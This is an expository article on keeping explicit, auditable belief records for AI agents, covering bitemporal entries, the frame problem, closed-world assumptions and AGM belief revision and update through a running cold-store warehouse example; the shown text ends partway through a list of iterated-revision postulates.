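# Explicit, Auditable Records of What an AI Agent Believes About the World

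## What it means to write down the state an AI system acts on

An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions, such as editing a file, placing an order, or releasing a shipment, often without a person approving each step. To choose, it needs some picture of the current state of the world. In agents that run on a language model (a neural network that learns to continue text), this picture is usually spread across a running transcript of the agent's work, a store of saved notes, and the internal numbers of the network. A belief record gathers the picture into one explicit collection of statements that software can query and people can read. The agent treats these statements as describing the world. Each is stored as an entry with its source, the period it covers, a degree of confidence, and a list of what it is based on. This information lets people correct the entry, withdraw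 it, or find out a year later why the agent acted as it did.

The word "belief" carries no claim about a machine's mind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, use it for evidence-based commitments that a system stores, updates and queries, and that influence what it does next. They expressly decline to credit language models with human-like beliefs. The usage is older than language models. In the belief-desire-intention tradition, a family of agent designs that took shape around 1990, programmers give an agent its beliefs, goals and plans as separate data structures, and *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes the beliefs as possibly incomplete and possibly incorrect information. The designers of *SPA* (2020), a system of talking characters in virtual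 environments, use the word for just that reason: what the agent holds may be wrong. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) is more deflationary, and treats the belief label in such designs as little more than a symbol for the agent's state information. An auditor can live with the deflation. It is enough that the system stores something, that the something may be false, and that an action depends on it. (The last of these needs checking for each system, since a language model's internal representations can drive an action whatever the record contains.)

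### A cold store over four days

A medicine warehouse keeps stock in a cold store, and an agent decides when each batch leaves. On Monday a sensor in the store reads 5 °C. Under a warehouse rule, stock kept below 8 °C is fit for use. The agent concludes that a batch is fit and ships it on Tuesday. On Wednesday engineers report that the sensor has been out of calibration since Sunday. On Thursday the cooling fails.

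The world state is how things actually stood, including the true temperature on Monday, which nobody in the story learns. The sensor's "5 °C" is an observation. "The batch is fit" is a conclusion, which the agent reached by applying the rule and assuming, without saying so, that the sensor was right. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the hidden state of a long problem, the model's written trace, and the controller's belief about the state. They warn that the trace can reveal parts of the process without faithfully reporting the hidden state or the belief. Their "belief" is a belief state, meaning a probability distribution over the possible world states. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) keeps such a distribution, over a finite list of states, outside the language model. A belief record can also hold probabilities, but it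 consists of separate statements.

A log, unlike the record, lists events in the order they arrived. The log entry "The sensor reported 5 °C on Monday" stays true after Wednesday's news, which undermines the record's claim that "The store was at 5 °C on Monday." *ESAA-Conversational* (2026), a memory design for coding agents, builds on this difference. Its log accepts only additions and serves as the source of truth, while software derives the current state from the log and can check the result against it. In the warehouse example, this derivation takes some judgement, because concluding "fit for use" from the readings also requires the rule and trust in the sensor.

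An agent's memory is a looser category, covering whatever it keeps from earlier interactions, such as user preferences, skills and summaries of old conversations. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) extends persistent state to include permissions, credentials and open commitments. Many memory systems let items fade with time. In *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, Roynard (2026) objects that this treats facts as if they were experiences. NornicDB, a database for agents, gives general facts a half-life of 69 days, but a research finding does not become less true with age. Roynard proposes that a newer claim supersede the older one, with both kept on file. Roynard's principle that facts do not expire suits research findings better than cold stores, where Monday's temperature is poor evidence of Thursday's. Even there, a temperature reading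 should stop guiding shipments because the period it covers has ended, regardless of how often anyone has looked it up.

"World model" has several meanings. The textbook section *Agents Modeling the World*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses "model" for a representation of the world's state, its dynamics, or both. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for whom world models are "persistent, stable, updatable" representations of things in some slice of the world, which is close to a belief record. According to Worden, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses the term for a system that assigns probabilities to rival hypotheses. It is clearer to keep the term for a description of how states change, such as how fast the store warms once the cooling stops, because an agent's record of the current state and its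 model of change can be wrong independently. An agent may be right that the cooling stopped at noon on Thursday and wrong about how many hours the stock has left. Prediction alone is also a poor substitute for observation. The textbook gives the example of a robot that estimates its position only from its own movements, so that small errors accumulate until the estimate is useless.

Training also stores facts in a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. This lets a model generate the statement that many vaccines need refrigeration. Roynard notes that facts stored this way are lossy, impossible to attribute to a source, and fixed until someone retrains the model. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) lists weights, the prompt and external storage as the usual places for an agent's memory.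 Because Monday's reading did not exist when the model was trained, it can reach a running agent only through the prompt or external storage.

### One entry and what can happen to it

Here is the entry the shipment depended on, as it stood on Monday. The batch number, times and confidence figure are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Statement | Batch 12 is fit for use |
| Valid time | From Monday 09:00, no end set |
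| Transaction time | From Monday 09:02, no end set |
| Source | The agent's own inference, from a cold-store sensor reading |
| Confidence | 0.95 |
| Support | The entry "the cold store is at 5 °C"; the 8 °C rule |
| Status | Active |

Valid time is the period in which the statement is true in the world, and transaction time is the period in which the record contains it. An entry that supports another can itself depend on further support. The temperature entry, for example, depends on the sensor's reading and the assumption that the sensor is accurate.

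Working systems keep different subsets of these parts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives each memory four timestamps, marking the start and end of each period. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system in which each unit has an identifier, free-form content, a priority, a source, a status and links to the units it depends on, but no confidence figure. Ding and colleagues add authority (whatever permits an item to influence an action) and scope (the users and tasks it may serve). They also observe that most memory systems explicitly represent only the content, which is the top row of the table.

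The agent writes the entry on Monday. On Tuesday, before the truck leaves, it queries the record about the batch and gets the entry back.

Wednesday brings two operations. The engineers' report shows that the assumption about the sensor had been false since Sunday, and replacing it with "the sensor has been out of calibration since Sunday" is a revision: the agent's earlier belief about that same stretch of time was mistaken. The temperature entry now has no support, and so neither does the entry about the batch. Both undergo retraction, which changes their status and ends their transaction time on Wednesday. Retraction leaves the matter open. The store may have been at 5 °C all along, or at 11 °C, and an agent that now wrote "the batch is unfit" would have no better grounds than before. (Recalling the shipment may still be the sensible thing to do.)

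Suppose the record also contains "the cooling is running", which came from the cooling unit's own status signal. That entry was correct on Monday and still correct on Wednesday, so when the cooling fails on Thursday, the agent has no error to fix. Instead, it performs an update by ending the old entry's valid time on Thursday and adding a new entry, "the cooling has failed", whose valid time begins then.

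On Friday, a manager can run an as-of query to see what the record contained on Tuesday about Batch 12. The query returns the table above, including the 0.95, even though the agent has since retracted the entry. This works only if new versions never overwrite old ones. In Niksarli and Baheti's store, each memory has a permanent identity and a chain of versions, and each version has a valid-time period and a transaction-time period. Changing a memory closes the old version's transaction-time period and adds a new version. Deleting a memory closes both periods but keeps the content. However, the store uses the same update command for corrections and real changes, so the difference between Wednesday and Thursday would depend on whatever valid times the calling program supplies.

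### From sentences to transcripts

The idea of a program that acts on explicit statements is about as old as AI. In the late 1950s John McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program that would decide what to do by drawing conclusions from sentences in a formal language. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) traces the next stages, from the truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s to the theory of belief revision that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Truth maintenance systems stored the reasons for each conclusion. The 1985 theory describes how a rational agent should give up beliefs when new information contradicts them.

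In ReAct, an influential early design for language-model agents, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and the software appends everything to a growing text that the model receives again at each step. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, call this the context-as-state convention. It doesn't deliberately discard anything, but the model has to find the relevant facts in an ever longer history. They used a language model to search for small programs that update a compact state after every step and discard the raw history. The best of these programs cut the model's average input by up to 71% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and by up to 57% in ScienceWorld, which simulates science tasks. Success rates did not differ systematically from those with the full history (1.7 percentage points higher,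 with a 95% interval from 1.8 lower to 5.3 higher).

So an agent can act well on a record that is much shorter than its transcript and that a person can inspect. But the search kept whatever preserved success at the task, and a reviewer may need more than that. A program that stored only "Batch 12: fit" would have shipped the medicine on Tuesday just as reliably as one that also stored why the batch was fit. Research has also paid more attention to retrieving stored state than to auditing it. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 touch on retrieving stored state, 88 on auditing it and 27 on rolling back what it caused.

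### What the transcript leaves hard to answer

A transcript of the warehouse's week contains every event in order, so anyone can find Monday's reading. It is harder to tell whether the agent still believes the batch is fit. Monday's statement that it is fit is still there, with nothing attached to cancel it, and a reader has to connect it with a report about a sensor from two days later. The reader would also have to search for every other batch that the agent cleared based on that sensor.

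It is also unclear what the agent based the shipment on. The conclusion about the batch comes before the shipment in the text, but so does everything else from Monday, and the agent might have relied on a supplier's certificate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents keep track of evidence, finds that systems often record sources or tool calls but seldom connect these records to the support for each claim. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) describes the problem in games where some players are secretly werewolves. A log shows whom an agent voted against but not whom it suspected. Li and colleagues list questions that developers cannot consistently answer today, including what changed the agent's belief and which source caused the change.

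Changes over time make this worse. On Tuesday the agent believed the store was cold, but by Friday it no longer did. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that a single time axis cannot distinguish a change in the world after a decision from a later correction of what the agent had believed. The warehouse example has both, a day apart, and only the correction casts doubt on Tuesday's shipment. *Time and Space* (2026), which describes a memory design for personal assistants, distinguishes the question "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" from whether the trip was still planned on a given date. *post-graph-rag* (2026) argues that explaining a decision requires reconstructing the answer the system would have given at the time, which can differ from what was true then.

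Each time a model rereads an agent's history, it makes a new inference, which can differ from the one the agent made before it acted. A capable model could reread five lines about a cold store and get all of this right, but a history may run to thousands of lines. Fan and colleagues examined a memory test in which every needed fact was already in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and AI judges from two model families attributed 16 of the failures to the model using a stale or incomplete version of a fact. Human annotators blamed this cause less often, so 16 is best treated as an upper estimate. On the group's own benchmark, giving the model an explicit, structured state when it answered raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points across six memory and retrieval systems. Judging by a control matched for length and compute, the structure itself accounted for 15 to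 32 of those points.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) shows how an old sentence in a transcript can do harm. Agents moved and deleted files, some of them locked, while background events reported that a file's lock had flipped without saying whether it was now locked. The full history was always enough to work this out. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempted moves and deletions targeted a locked file, compared with about 2% when it reasoned before each action. In one set of 75 cases, the agent's earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and an event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the agent tried to move the file anyway 31 times with its notes still in the prompt and 10 times with them removed. Monday's "the batch is fit" is a note of this kind. The two models in the study are small by the standards of 2026, and stronger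 ones may well make fewer of these errors. But giving the models an accurate table of every file's lock and location, without the reasoning, did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning, which is a reason not to assume that an accurate record is enough.

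## How facts, actions and the unknown are represented

The file-moving agents that Mouseli and Moayedi studied had to work out which files were locked after a series of events. AI researchers have worked on this kind of problem since the 1960s, and much of their vocabulary comes from *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, by McCarthy and Hayes (1969). McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would choose actions by proving in formal logic that they would achieve its goal. Such a program needs statements about a world that changes as it acts.

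McCarthy and Hayes define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write one down in full, so a program holds some facts about a situation and derives others from them. A fluent is a function of situations, so its value can differ from one situation to the next. The temperature of the cold store is a fluent whose value is a number. "The cooling is on" is a fluent whose value is true or false, and CoolingOn(s) means that the cooling is on in situation s.

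In the situation calculus, the formal language that grew out of the 1969 paper, S0 is the initial situation and do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing action a in situation s. A statement can therefore be about the past, the present or a course of action that nobody has taken. *Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) points out that the language doesn't mark any situation as the current one. This gives it a form of valid time, counted in actions rather than hours, but it has no transaction time, because a statement about Monday's situation doesn't record when anyone came to believe it.

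### What an action leaves unchanged

The frame problem is how to avoid listing everything that each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes encountered it in an example where a person looks up a number in the phone book and then dials it. To prove that this will work, a program has to establish that the person still has a telephone after opening the phone book, but their axioms didn't guarantee it. They added a hypothesis that did, admitted that it was ad hoc, and noted that n actions and m fluents (facts that can change) might require mn such conditions. Later authors put the count at about 2mn, since a fluent can stay true or stay false. By that count, a warehouse program with 50 actions and 200 fluents would need about 20,000 statements like "loading a truck does not switch off the cooling".

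STRIPS, a planning program for a robot, avoids these statements by computing the new state outside the logic. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, represent the current state as a set of logical statements and give each action a precondition, an add list and a delete list. Shipping Batch 12 might have the precondition that the batch is in the cold store and fit for use. Its delete list would contain "Batch 12 is in the cold store" and its add list "Batch 12 is on the truck". The program checks the precondition, removes the one statement, inserts the other and carries everything else over. (Nilsson and Fikes call the set of statements a world model, but it is closer to a belief record.)

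Some statements are derived from others. "Batch 12 is next to Batch 13", for example, follows from the positions of the two batches and stops being true when one of them leaves. Listing every such consequence on every delete list would bring back much of the original burden, so Nilsson and Fikes store each derived statement with the basic statements it depends on. The program checks that those are still present before using the derived one.

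The logician Ray Reiter later showed how to keep the reasoning inside the logic without the long list. In Brachman and Levesque's derivation of his solution, a programmer lists, for each fluent, all the actions that can make it true and all those that can make it false. For example, switching the cooling on makes "the cooling is on" true, and switching it off or a breakdown makes it false. The programmer assumes these lists are complete. If the cooling was on and is now off, one of the listed causes must have occurred, and if none of them occurred, it must still be on. This inference replaces all the separate statements about which actions don't affect the cooling. *Explanation Closure, Action Closure* presents Reiter's method as an extension of earlier work that reasoned from a change to its possible explanations.

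Two further assumptions are necessary: no action makes the same fluent both true and false, and different action names refer to different actions. Everything about a fluent F then fits into one successor-state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

The symbol ≡ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". P(a, s) is the condition under which action a makes F true, and N(a, s) is the condition under which it makes F false. So F holds after an action if the action made it true, or if F held before and the action did not make it false. For the cooling, this becomes:

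CoolingOn(do(a, s)) ≡ a = SwitchOn ∨ (CoolingOn(s) ∧ a ≠ SwitchOff ∧ a ≠ BreakDown)

Suppose the cooling is on in S0, which is Monday. On Tuesday the agent ships Batch 12. Shipping is not SwitchOn, so the part before "or" is false. But the cooling was already on, and shipping is neither SwitchOff nor BreakDown, so the part after "or" is true. The cooling therefore stays on, without anyone having to write a rule about how shipping affects it. On Thursday the cooling breaks down. Both parts are false because the action is BreakDown, so the cooling is off.

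The 50 actions and 200 fluents now need 200 successor-state axioms, 50 axioms specifying when each action is possible, and the statements that keep action names distinct. Brachman and Levesque add that the axioms stay short only if few actions affect each fluent, and that the method works only for actions with deterministic effects.

The calculation for Thursday also relied on somebody telling the agent about the breakdown. An agent that applies the axiom only to its own actions would still conclude on Friday that the cooling is on. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter discuss this problem in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, where programs schedule meetings for different people. One option is to assume that every agent sees every action, which is often false. Another is for each agent to allow for any number of unseen actions at every step, but then it loses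 whatever it knew about fluents that others can change. They accept this loss because only one program can edit a given person's schedule, so that program always knows the schedule as recorded. They also mention a third approach, in which agents assume that there were no unseen actions and revise their beliefs when they find an inconsistency.

This suggests that a belief record should treat fluents differently according to who or what can change them. If only the agent can move batches, the record can safely keep a batch's location until the agent moves it. The cooling can change without any action by the agent, so the agent needs a new observation before it relies on Monday's entry for a shipment on Friday. A valid time of "from Monday 09:00, no end set" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

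### What a missing entry means

A STRIPS delete list contains statements that an action makes false and statements that may no longer be true after it. Once these are deleted, a reader cannot tell the two kinds apart, so the record needs a rule for interpreting missing statements.

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes two such rules. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a statement as false if it cannot derive it from the database. If an airline's database contains no flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the program concludes that there is no such flight. Under the open-world assumption, a program treats a statement it cannot derive as unknown. In one of the paper's examples, a database of four teachers and three students records four facts about who teaches whom. If someone asks which teachers do not teach student B, an open-world system returns nobody,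 because the database contains no negative facts. A closed-world system returns the two teachers with no recorded link to B. Recording the negatives would take eight more statements even in a database this small, so leaving them out is appealing.

The price is that the database must have no gaps in the area it covers. A textbook section on the subject has the franker title *Complete Knowledge Assumption*. In the warehouse, suppose Batch 13 arrives on Monday evening and nobody checks the temperature log from its journey. The record has no entry about its temperature. How the agent handles the batch depends on the assumption and on how the programmer phrased the question:

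| Question put to the record | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Did Batch 13 ever exceed 8 °C? | No, so the agent ships it | Unknown, so the agent checks the log |
| Did Batch 13 pass a temperature check? | No, so the agent holds it | Unknown, so the agent looks for a result |

The closed-world assumption treats "not checked" as "safe" with the first question, but errs towards caution with the second. A designer who wants the convenience of a closed world can reduce the danger by requiring a positive entry before shipment, so that a missing entry blocks the truck.

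Another remedy is to store "unknown" as a third value alongside true and false. Suppose a batch is fit only if it stayed cold and its seal is intact. If the seal is broken, the batch is unfit whatever its temperature was. If the seal is intact but the temperature history is unknown, its fitness is unknown. The agent can then treat "unknown" as a reason to investigate. Three values still lose some information. If a worker reports that Batch 13 is in bay A or bay B, the entries for both bays become "unknown", and the record no longer shows that one of the two must be right. Reiter's open-world queries can return "A or B" as an answer. Under the closed-world assumption the result is worse, because the program can derive neither location and so assumes both are false, which contradicts the report. Reiter proves that this contradiction cannot arise in a consistent database whose statements each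 contain at most one positive claim, a condition that "A or B" fails because it contains two.

In a purely open world, a planner has difficulty achieving a goal about every object of some kind, because there may be objects it has not heard of. It may also waste effort sensing what it already knows. To address these problems, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Efficient Sensor Management for Planning*, built a planner that reasons about local closed-world information, meaning statements that its knowledge of some limited area is complete. They tried it on a software agent working in UNIX. In the warehouse, an agent that has read the full list of batches in bay 3 without finding Batch 13 can conclude that the batch is not there, but it cannot draw the same conclusion about the other bays. The claim that the list is complete should also be an entry, with a source and a valid time, since it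 may stop being true when the next delivery arrives.

### Defaults and where they break

The closed-world assumption is a default, a conclusion that an agent may draw unless it has evidence to the contrary. Another default is what Baral and Gelfond (2005) call the common-sense law of inertia, that things normally remain as they are. Axioms about the effects of actions describe the exceptions. The warehouse agent also relied on a default that no one had written down when it trusted the sensor.

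Classical logic does not support default reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that adding a statement to a classical theory can add conclusions but never remove them, and Wednesday's report about the sensor has to remove one. Default reasoning therefore requires a logic in which new information can defeat an old conclusion, and a way to find everything that depended on that conclusion.

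Such logics turned out to be hard to get right. In the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. By inertia, the gun should stay loaded, so the victim should die. But a program that looks for the story with the fewest departures from inertia also finds one in which the gun comes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives. Each story contains one departure, so counting departures doesn't favor the sensible one. Reiter's successor-state axioms exclude the second story because they list the actions that unload a gun, and waiting is not among them.

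That list has to be right, however, and two further problems make this difficult. The first, the qualification problem, concerns the conditions an action needs to work. McCarthy and Hayes list ways in which looking up a number and dialling it might fail to start a conversation: the page may be missing, someone may have inked out the number, or the phone system may be down. They could add examples indefinitely. The cooling axiom has the same weakness, because under it SwitchOn always turns the cooling on, even during a power cut or with a broken compressor.

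McCarthy and Hayes proposed a rule for such cases. If something normally holds, and is consistent with everything else the program has accepted, the program may conclude that it probably holds. They attached no number to "probably", and doubted that the information needed to assign one would ordinarily be available. They called these ideas very tentative. No program can carry out the consistency test in general, so a working version must use a limited check. In the warehouse, the check might be a search for reports of sensor faults. On Tuesday it would have found none, because the engineers had not yet looked. The default would have allowed the shipment, just as the closed-world rule did for Batch 13. The default's advantage is that "no known fault in the sensor" can appear in the entry's support, where a reviewer can see that nobody verified it.

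Indirect effects cause the ramification problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard without considering that a spoon in the cup moves too. In the warehouse, Thursday's breakdown makes "the cooling is on" false, but if "Batch 13 is fit" is a separate fluent, inertia keeps it true while the store warms up. Lespérance and colleagues assume there are no indirect effects, and refer to an extension that compiles them into the successor-state axioms. A designer could also follow STRIPS and derive fitness from temperature, but the temperature would still have to change in the record. The basic situation calculus cannot express how long anything takes, so it cannot represent stock that spoils six hours after the cooling stops.

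According to the encyclopedia, the technical frame problem is more or less solved, but a wider problem, pressed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor among others, is still open. This is the problem of how a robot could establish that it has changed every belief its action affected. Many programs follow what the computer scientist Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to change the facts known to be affected and leave the rest alone. This works to the extent that a programmer has anticipated what can affect what.

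### State outside the transcript in language-model agents

Writing out fluents and causes by hand takes a lot of work, and some language-model agents keep a looser kind of state. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) groups four such designs: Statler, StateAct and QuBE from 2024, and ABBEL from 2025. All of them store a compact description of task-relevant facts, either as text or in a structured form, and update it as observations arrive, so the model doesn't have to rely on the history alone. They mostly hold a single estimate of the current state. For the cold store, that would be something like "5 °C, cooling on", with no list of other possibilities.

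In STRIPS, recording a shipment cannot change the entry about the cooling, because the cooling is not on the action's add list or delete list. A language model that rewrites a whole summary after each step may drop or alter the line about the cooling while recording the shipment. A designer can instead have the model propose individual additions and deletions, which ordinary software then applies, leaving all other entries unchanged.

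Kumar and colleagues' own system for ALFWorld, the household simulation, is closer to the older methods. Hand-written rules read the game's text and keep track of facts such as where the agent is and what it is carrying. An existing component called WALL-E checks whether a proposed action is valid in the current state and, if it is not, sends the model an explanation so that it can choose again. This is the role that preconditions play in STRIPS. The system also uses local closed-world reasoning: once the agent has looked in a drawer and not found the mug, the mug is not in that drawer, but it may be in any place the agent has not searched. (For these hidden locations the system stores probabilities.)

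Kumar and colleagues tested three language models, each with two agent designs, in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and a grid-world game called BabyAI. They left the models unchanged and varied only the information available to them. Agents that could query the tracked state did better when part of the environment was hidden. Because that state included the probabilities, the improvement cannot be credited to the plain facts about location and inventory alone, and the study did not compare the system with Statler or the other three designs. The game's code fixes where each object can start, and Kumar and colleagues built that knowledge into the system's rules, an advantage few real agents have.

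## Correcting a mistake and following a change in the world

In STRIPS, a programmer lists in advance the entries that each action makes false. When an agent learns that an entry was wrong all along, it has no such list to follow. Suppose the record contains three entries: the store stayed below 8 °C, Batch 12 was in the store the whole time, and stock kept below 8 °C is fit for use. A laboratory then tests Batch 12 and finds it spoiled. If the agent accepts the result, it has to give up at least one of the three entries, and logic alone does not determine which.

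Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) set out conditions that a rational choice should meet. Their theory is known by their initials, AGM.

### Three operations and eight conditions

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains everything that follows logically from its own members. If Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of the statements in A, then K = Cn(K). The theory has three operations:

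- Expansion, K + p, adds the statement p and all that follows from it, and removes nothing. In symbols, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Contraction leaves the matter open, as the retraction of Wednesday's entries did, but a belief set contains no information about which beliefs supported which. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision out of the other two operations:

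K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept that Batch 12 is spoiled, the agent first stops believing that it is not spoiled and then adds the laboratory's result.

The eight conditions on revision are called postulates. The symbols below come from *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026), adapted to a single agent.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
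|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is again a belief set |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | It adds nothing beyond p and what follows from p with the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Only self-contradictory information can make the beliefs contradictory |
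| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | The wording of the information makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together yields no more than revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, it yields no less either |

A system that meets these postulates avoids certain errors, but it may still forget far too much. For example, an agent could respond to every contradiction by discarding all its old beliefs and keeping only the new statement and its consequences. Logicians call this full-meet revision, and it satisfies all eight postulates. After the laboratory's report, such an agent would no longer know where any of its other batches were.

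To choose better, the agent needs an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up. If the warehouse rule and the batch's location are more entrenched than the temperature, the agent responds to the laboratory's result by removing the temperature entry. A consequence must be at least as entrenched as any belief that implies it, since the agent cannot drop the consequence and keep that belief. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, points out that two people with the same beliefs may revise them differently because one holds some of them more firmly than the other does.

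The same preferences can take the form of a ranking of possible worlds, where a world is a complete description of how things might stand. Rank 0 contains the worlds the agent considers most plausible, and it believes whatever is true in all of them. To revise by p, it moves to the most plausible worlds in which p is true. On Monday the agent might rank three worlds as follows:

- The sensor is accurate and the store is cold: rank 0.
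- The sensor is faulty and the store is cold: rank 1.
- The sensor is faulty and the store is warm: rank 1.

An accurate sensor in a warm store would not have read 5 °C. When the engineers report the fault, the two worlds at rank 1 become the most plausible. The store is cold in one and warm in the other, so the agent no longer has a belief about the temperature, which is the result the warehouse needed on Wednesday. But if the agent had put the warm store at rank 2, it would have kept believing that the store was cold. Both rankings satisfy the postulates. As Almeida and Casals note, the theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts.

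### Belief sets and belief bases

No computer can store a belief set directly. If "the cooling is on" is in the set, so is "the cooling is on or Batch 12 is in Toulouse", and so on without end. A stored record is a belief base, a finite collection of statements that a person or system entered. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed the theory of such bases in the 1990s. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026), which applies belief revision to maintaining documents, favors bases because a document also cannot contain every sentence that its sentences imply.

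When an agent drops a false belief, a base preserves more of the other information if each entry states only one fact. Suppose one record has separate entries for "the cooling is on" and "the door is shut", while another has the single entry "the cooling is on and the door is shut". Both imply the same things, so AGM would treat them as one belief set. When the agent learns that the cooling is off, the first record keeps its entry about the door, but the second loses its only entry and the information about the door with it.

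The difference also affects a long dispute about contraction. The Recovery postulate requires that an agent which gives up p and then accepts p again gets back everything it started with:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Suppose the agent believes that Batch 12 was in the cold store on Sunday, and therefore that it was in the warehouse. A delivery note suggests that the batch may have arrived only on Monday, so the agent stops believing that it was in the warehouse on Sunday and must also stop believing that it was in the cold store. Then a gate log shows that the batch was in the warehouse on Sunday, but not where in the warehouse it was. Under Recovery, the agent must again believe that the batch was in the cold store, although the batch could have spent Sunday on the loading dock.

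This happens because a belief set that contains "Batch 12 was in the cold store" also contains "if Batch 12 was in the warehouse, it was in the cold store". Recovery keeps the conditional after the contraction, so when the agent learns from the gate log that the batch was in the warehouse, it again concludes that the batch was in the cold store. In a belief base, nobody wrote the conditional down, so the gate log doesn't restore the location. Makinson described Recovery as the one basic contraction postulate open to question. Its defenders can reply that it prevents waste, since the other basic postulates for contraction would let an agent discard everything it believed to get rid of one statement. Hansson's postulates for bases address the waste by allowing the agent to remove a statement only if it helped to imply the one being given up.

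Recovery makes no difference to revision, because contractions that violate it produce the same revisions through the Levi identity as contractions that satisfy it. Recovery matters only when an agent gives up a belief without adopting its opposite, as the warehouse agent did on Wednesday.

### Revision and update, world by world

AGM assumes that the old beliefs and the new information describe the same situation. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon showed that news of a change in the world calls for a different operation, with different postulates.

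Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of two batches, X and Y, is in the cold store. It considers two worlds possible, one where only X is there and one where only Y is there.

A clerk reports that X has been in the store all along. This is information about the situation the agent already had beliefs about, so the agent revises those beliefs. It keeps the world in which X is alone in the store, because the report is true there, and drops the other. Since Y is not in the store in the remaining world, the agent concludes that Y is somewhere else.

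Suppose instead that a worker has just carried out an order to have X in the store, moving it in if it wasn't already there. The agent has no reason to drop either world, since either could have been true before the worker acted, so it updates each one. If X was alone in the store, nothing has changed. If Y was alone, both are now there, since moving X in does not take Y out. The agent now knows that X is in the store but not whether Y is.

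| World before the news | Revision: X was there all along | Update: X has just been put there |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | Kept: X alone | Becomes X alone |
| Y alone | Dropped | Becomes X and Y |
| Conclusion about Y | Not in the store | Unknown |

In symbols, let [K] be the set of worlds that are compatible with the agent's beliefs. Revision looks at [K] as a whole and picks the most plausible worlds where p is true. Update, written K ◇ p, treats each world separately:

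[K ◇ p] = the union, over every world w in [K], of the worlds closest to w in which p is true

"Closest" means with as few changes as possible, which is the common-sense law of inertia applied to one world at a time.

An everyday report may call for both revision and update. If the worker adds that X had been outside until that moment, this is a fact about the earlier situation, so the agent should first revise, dropping the world where X was already in the store, and then update. It ends up sure that both batches are in the store.

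Update violates Vacuity. The statement "X is in the store" contradicts nothing the agent believed, so under Vacuity the agent would add it and conclude that Y is elsewhere. An agent that handled every message as AGM requires would go wrong whenever the world had changed. A system can separate revision from update by the kind of source, as the experiments in *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* do. There, improving English Wikipedia articles from other-language editions counts as revision, and rewriting reports as their sources evolve counts as update. Messages to a warehouse agent are rarely sorted this way. "Y is not in the store" might correct an old error or report that Y has left, and the agent needs to know when the fact held to tell which.

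### One revision after another

AGM constrains a single revision. It determines what the agent believes afterwards but not how firmly, so the ordering for the next revision could be almost anything. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl (1997) added four postulates about what should happen when an agent learns p and then q:

- DP1: If q implies p, the result is the same as learning q alone. "Batch 12 is in the warehouse" makes no difference once the agent hears "Batch 12 is in bay A of the warehouse".
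- DP2: If q contradicts p, the result is again the same as learning q alone.
- DP3: If learning q alone would leave the agent believing p, so does learning p and then q.
- DP4: If learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, neither does learning p and then q.

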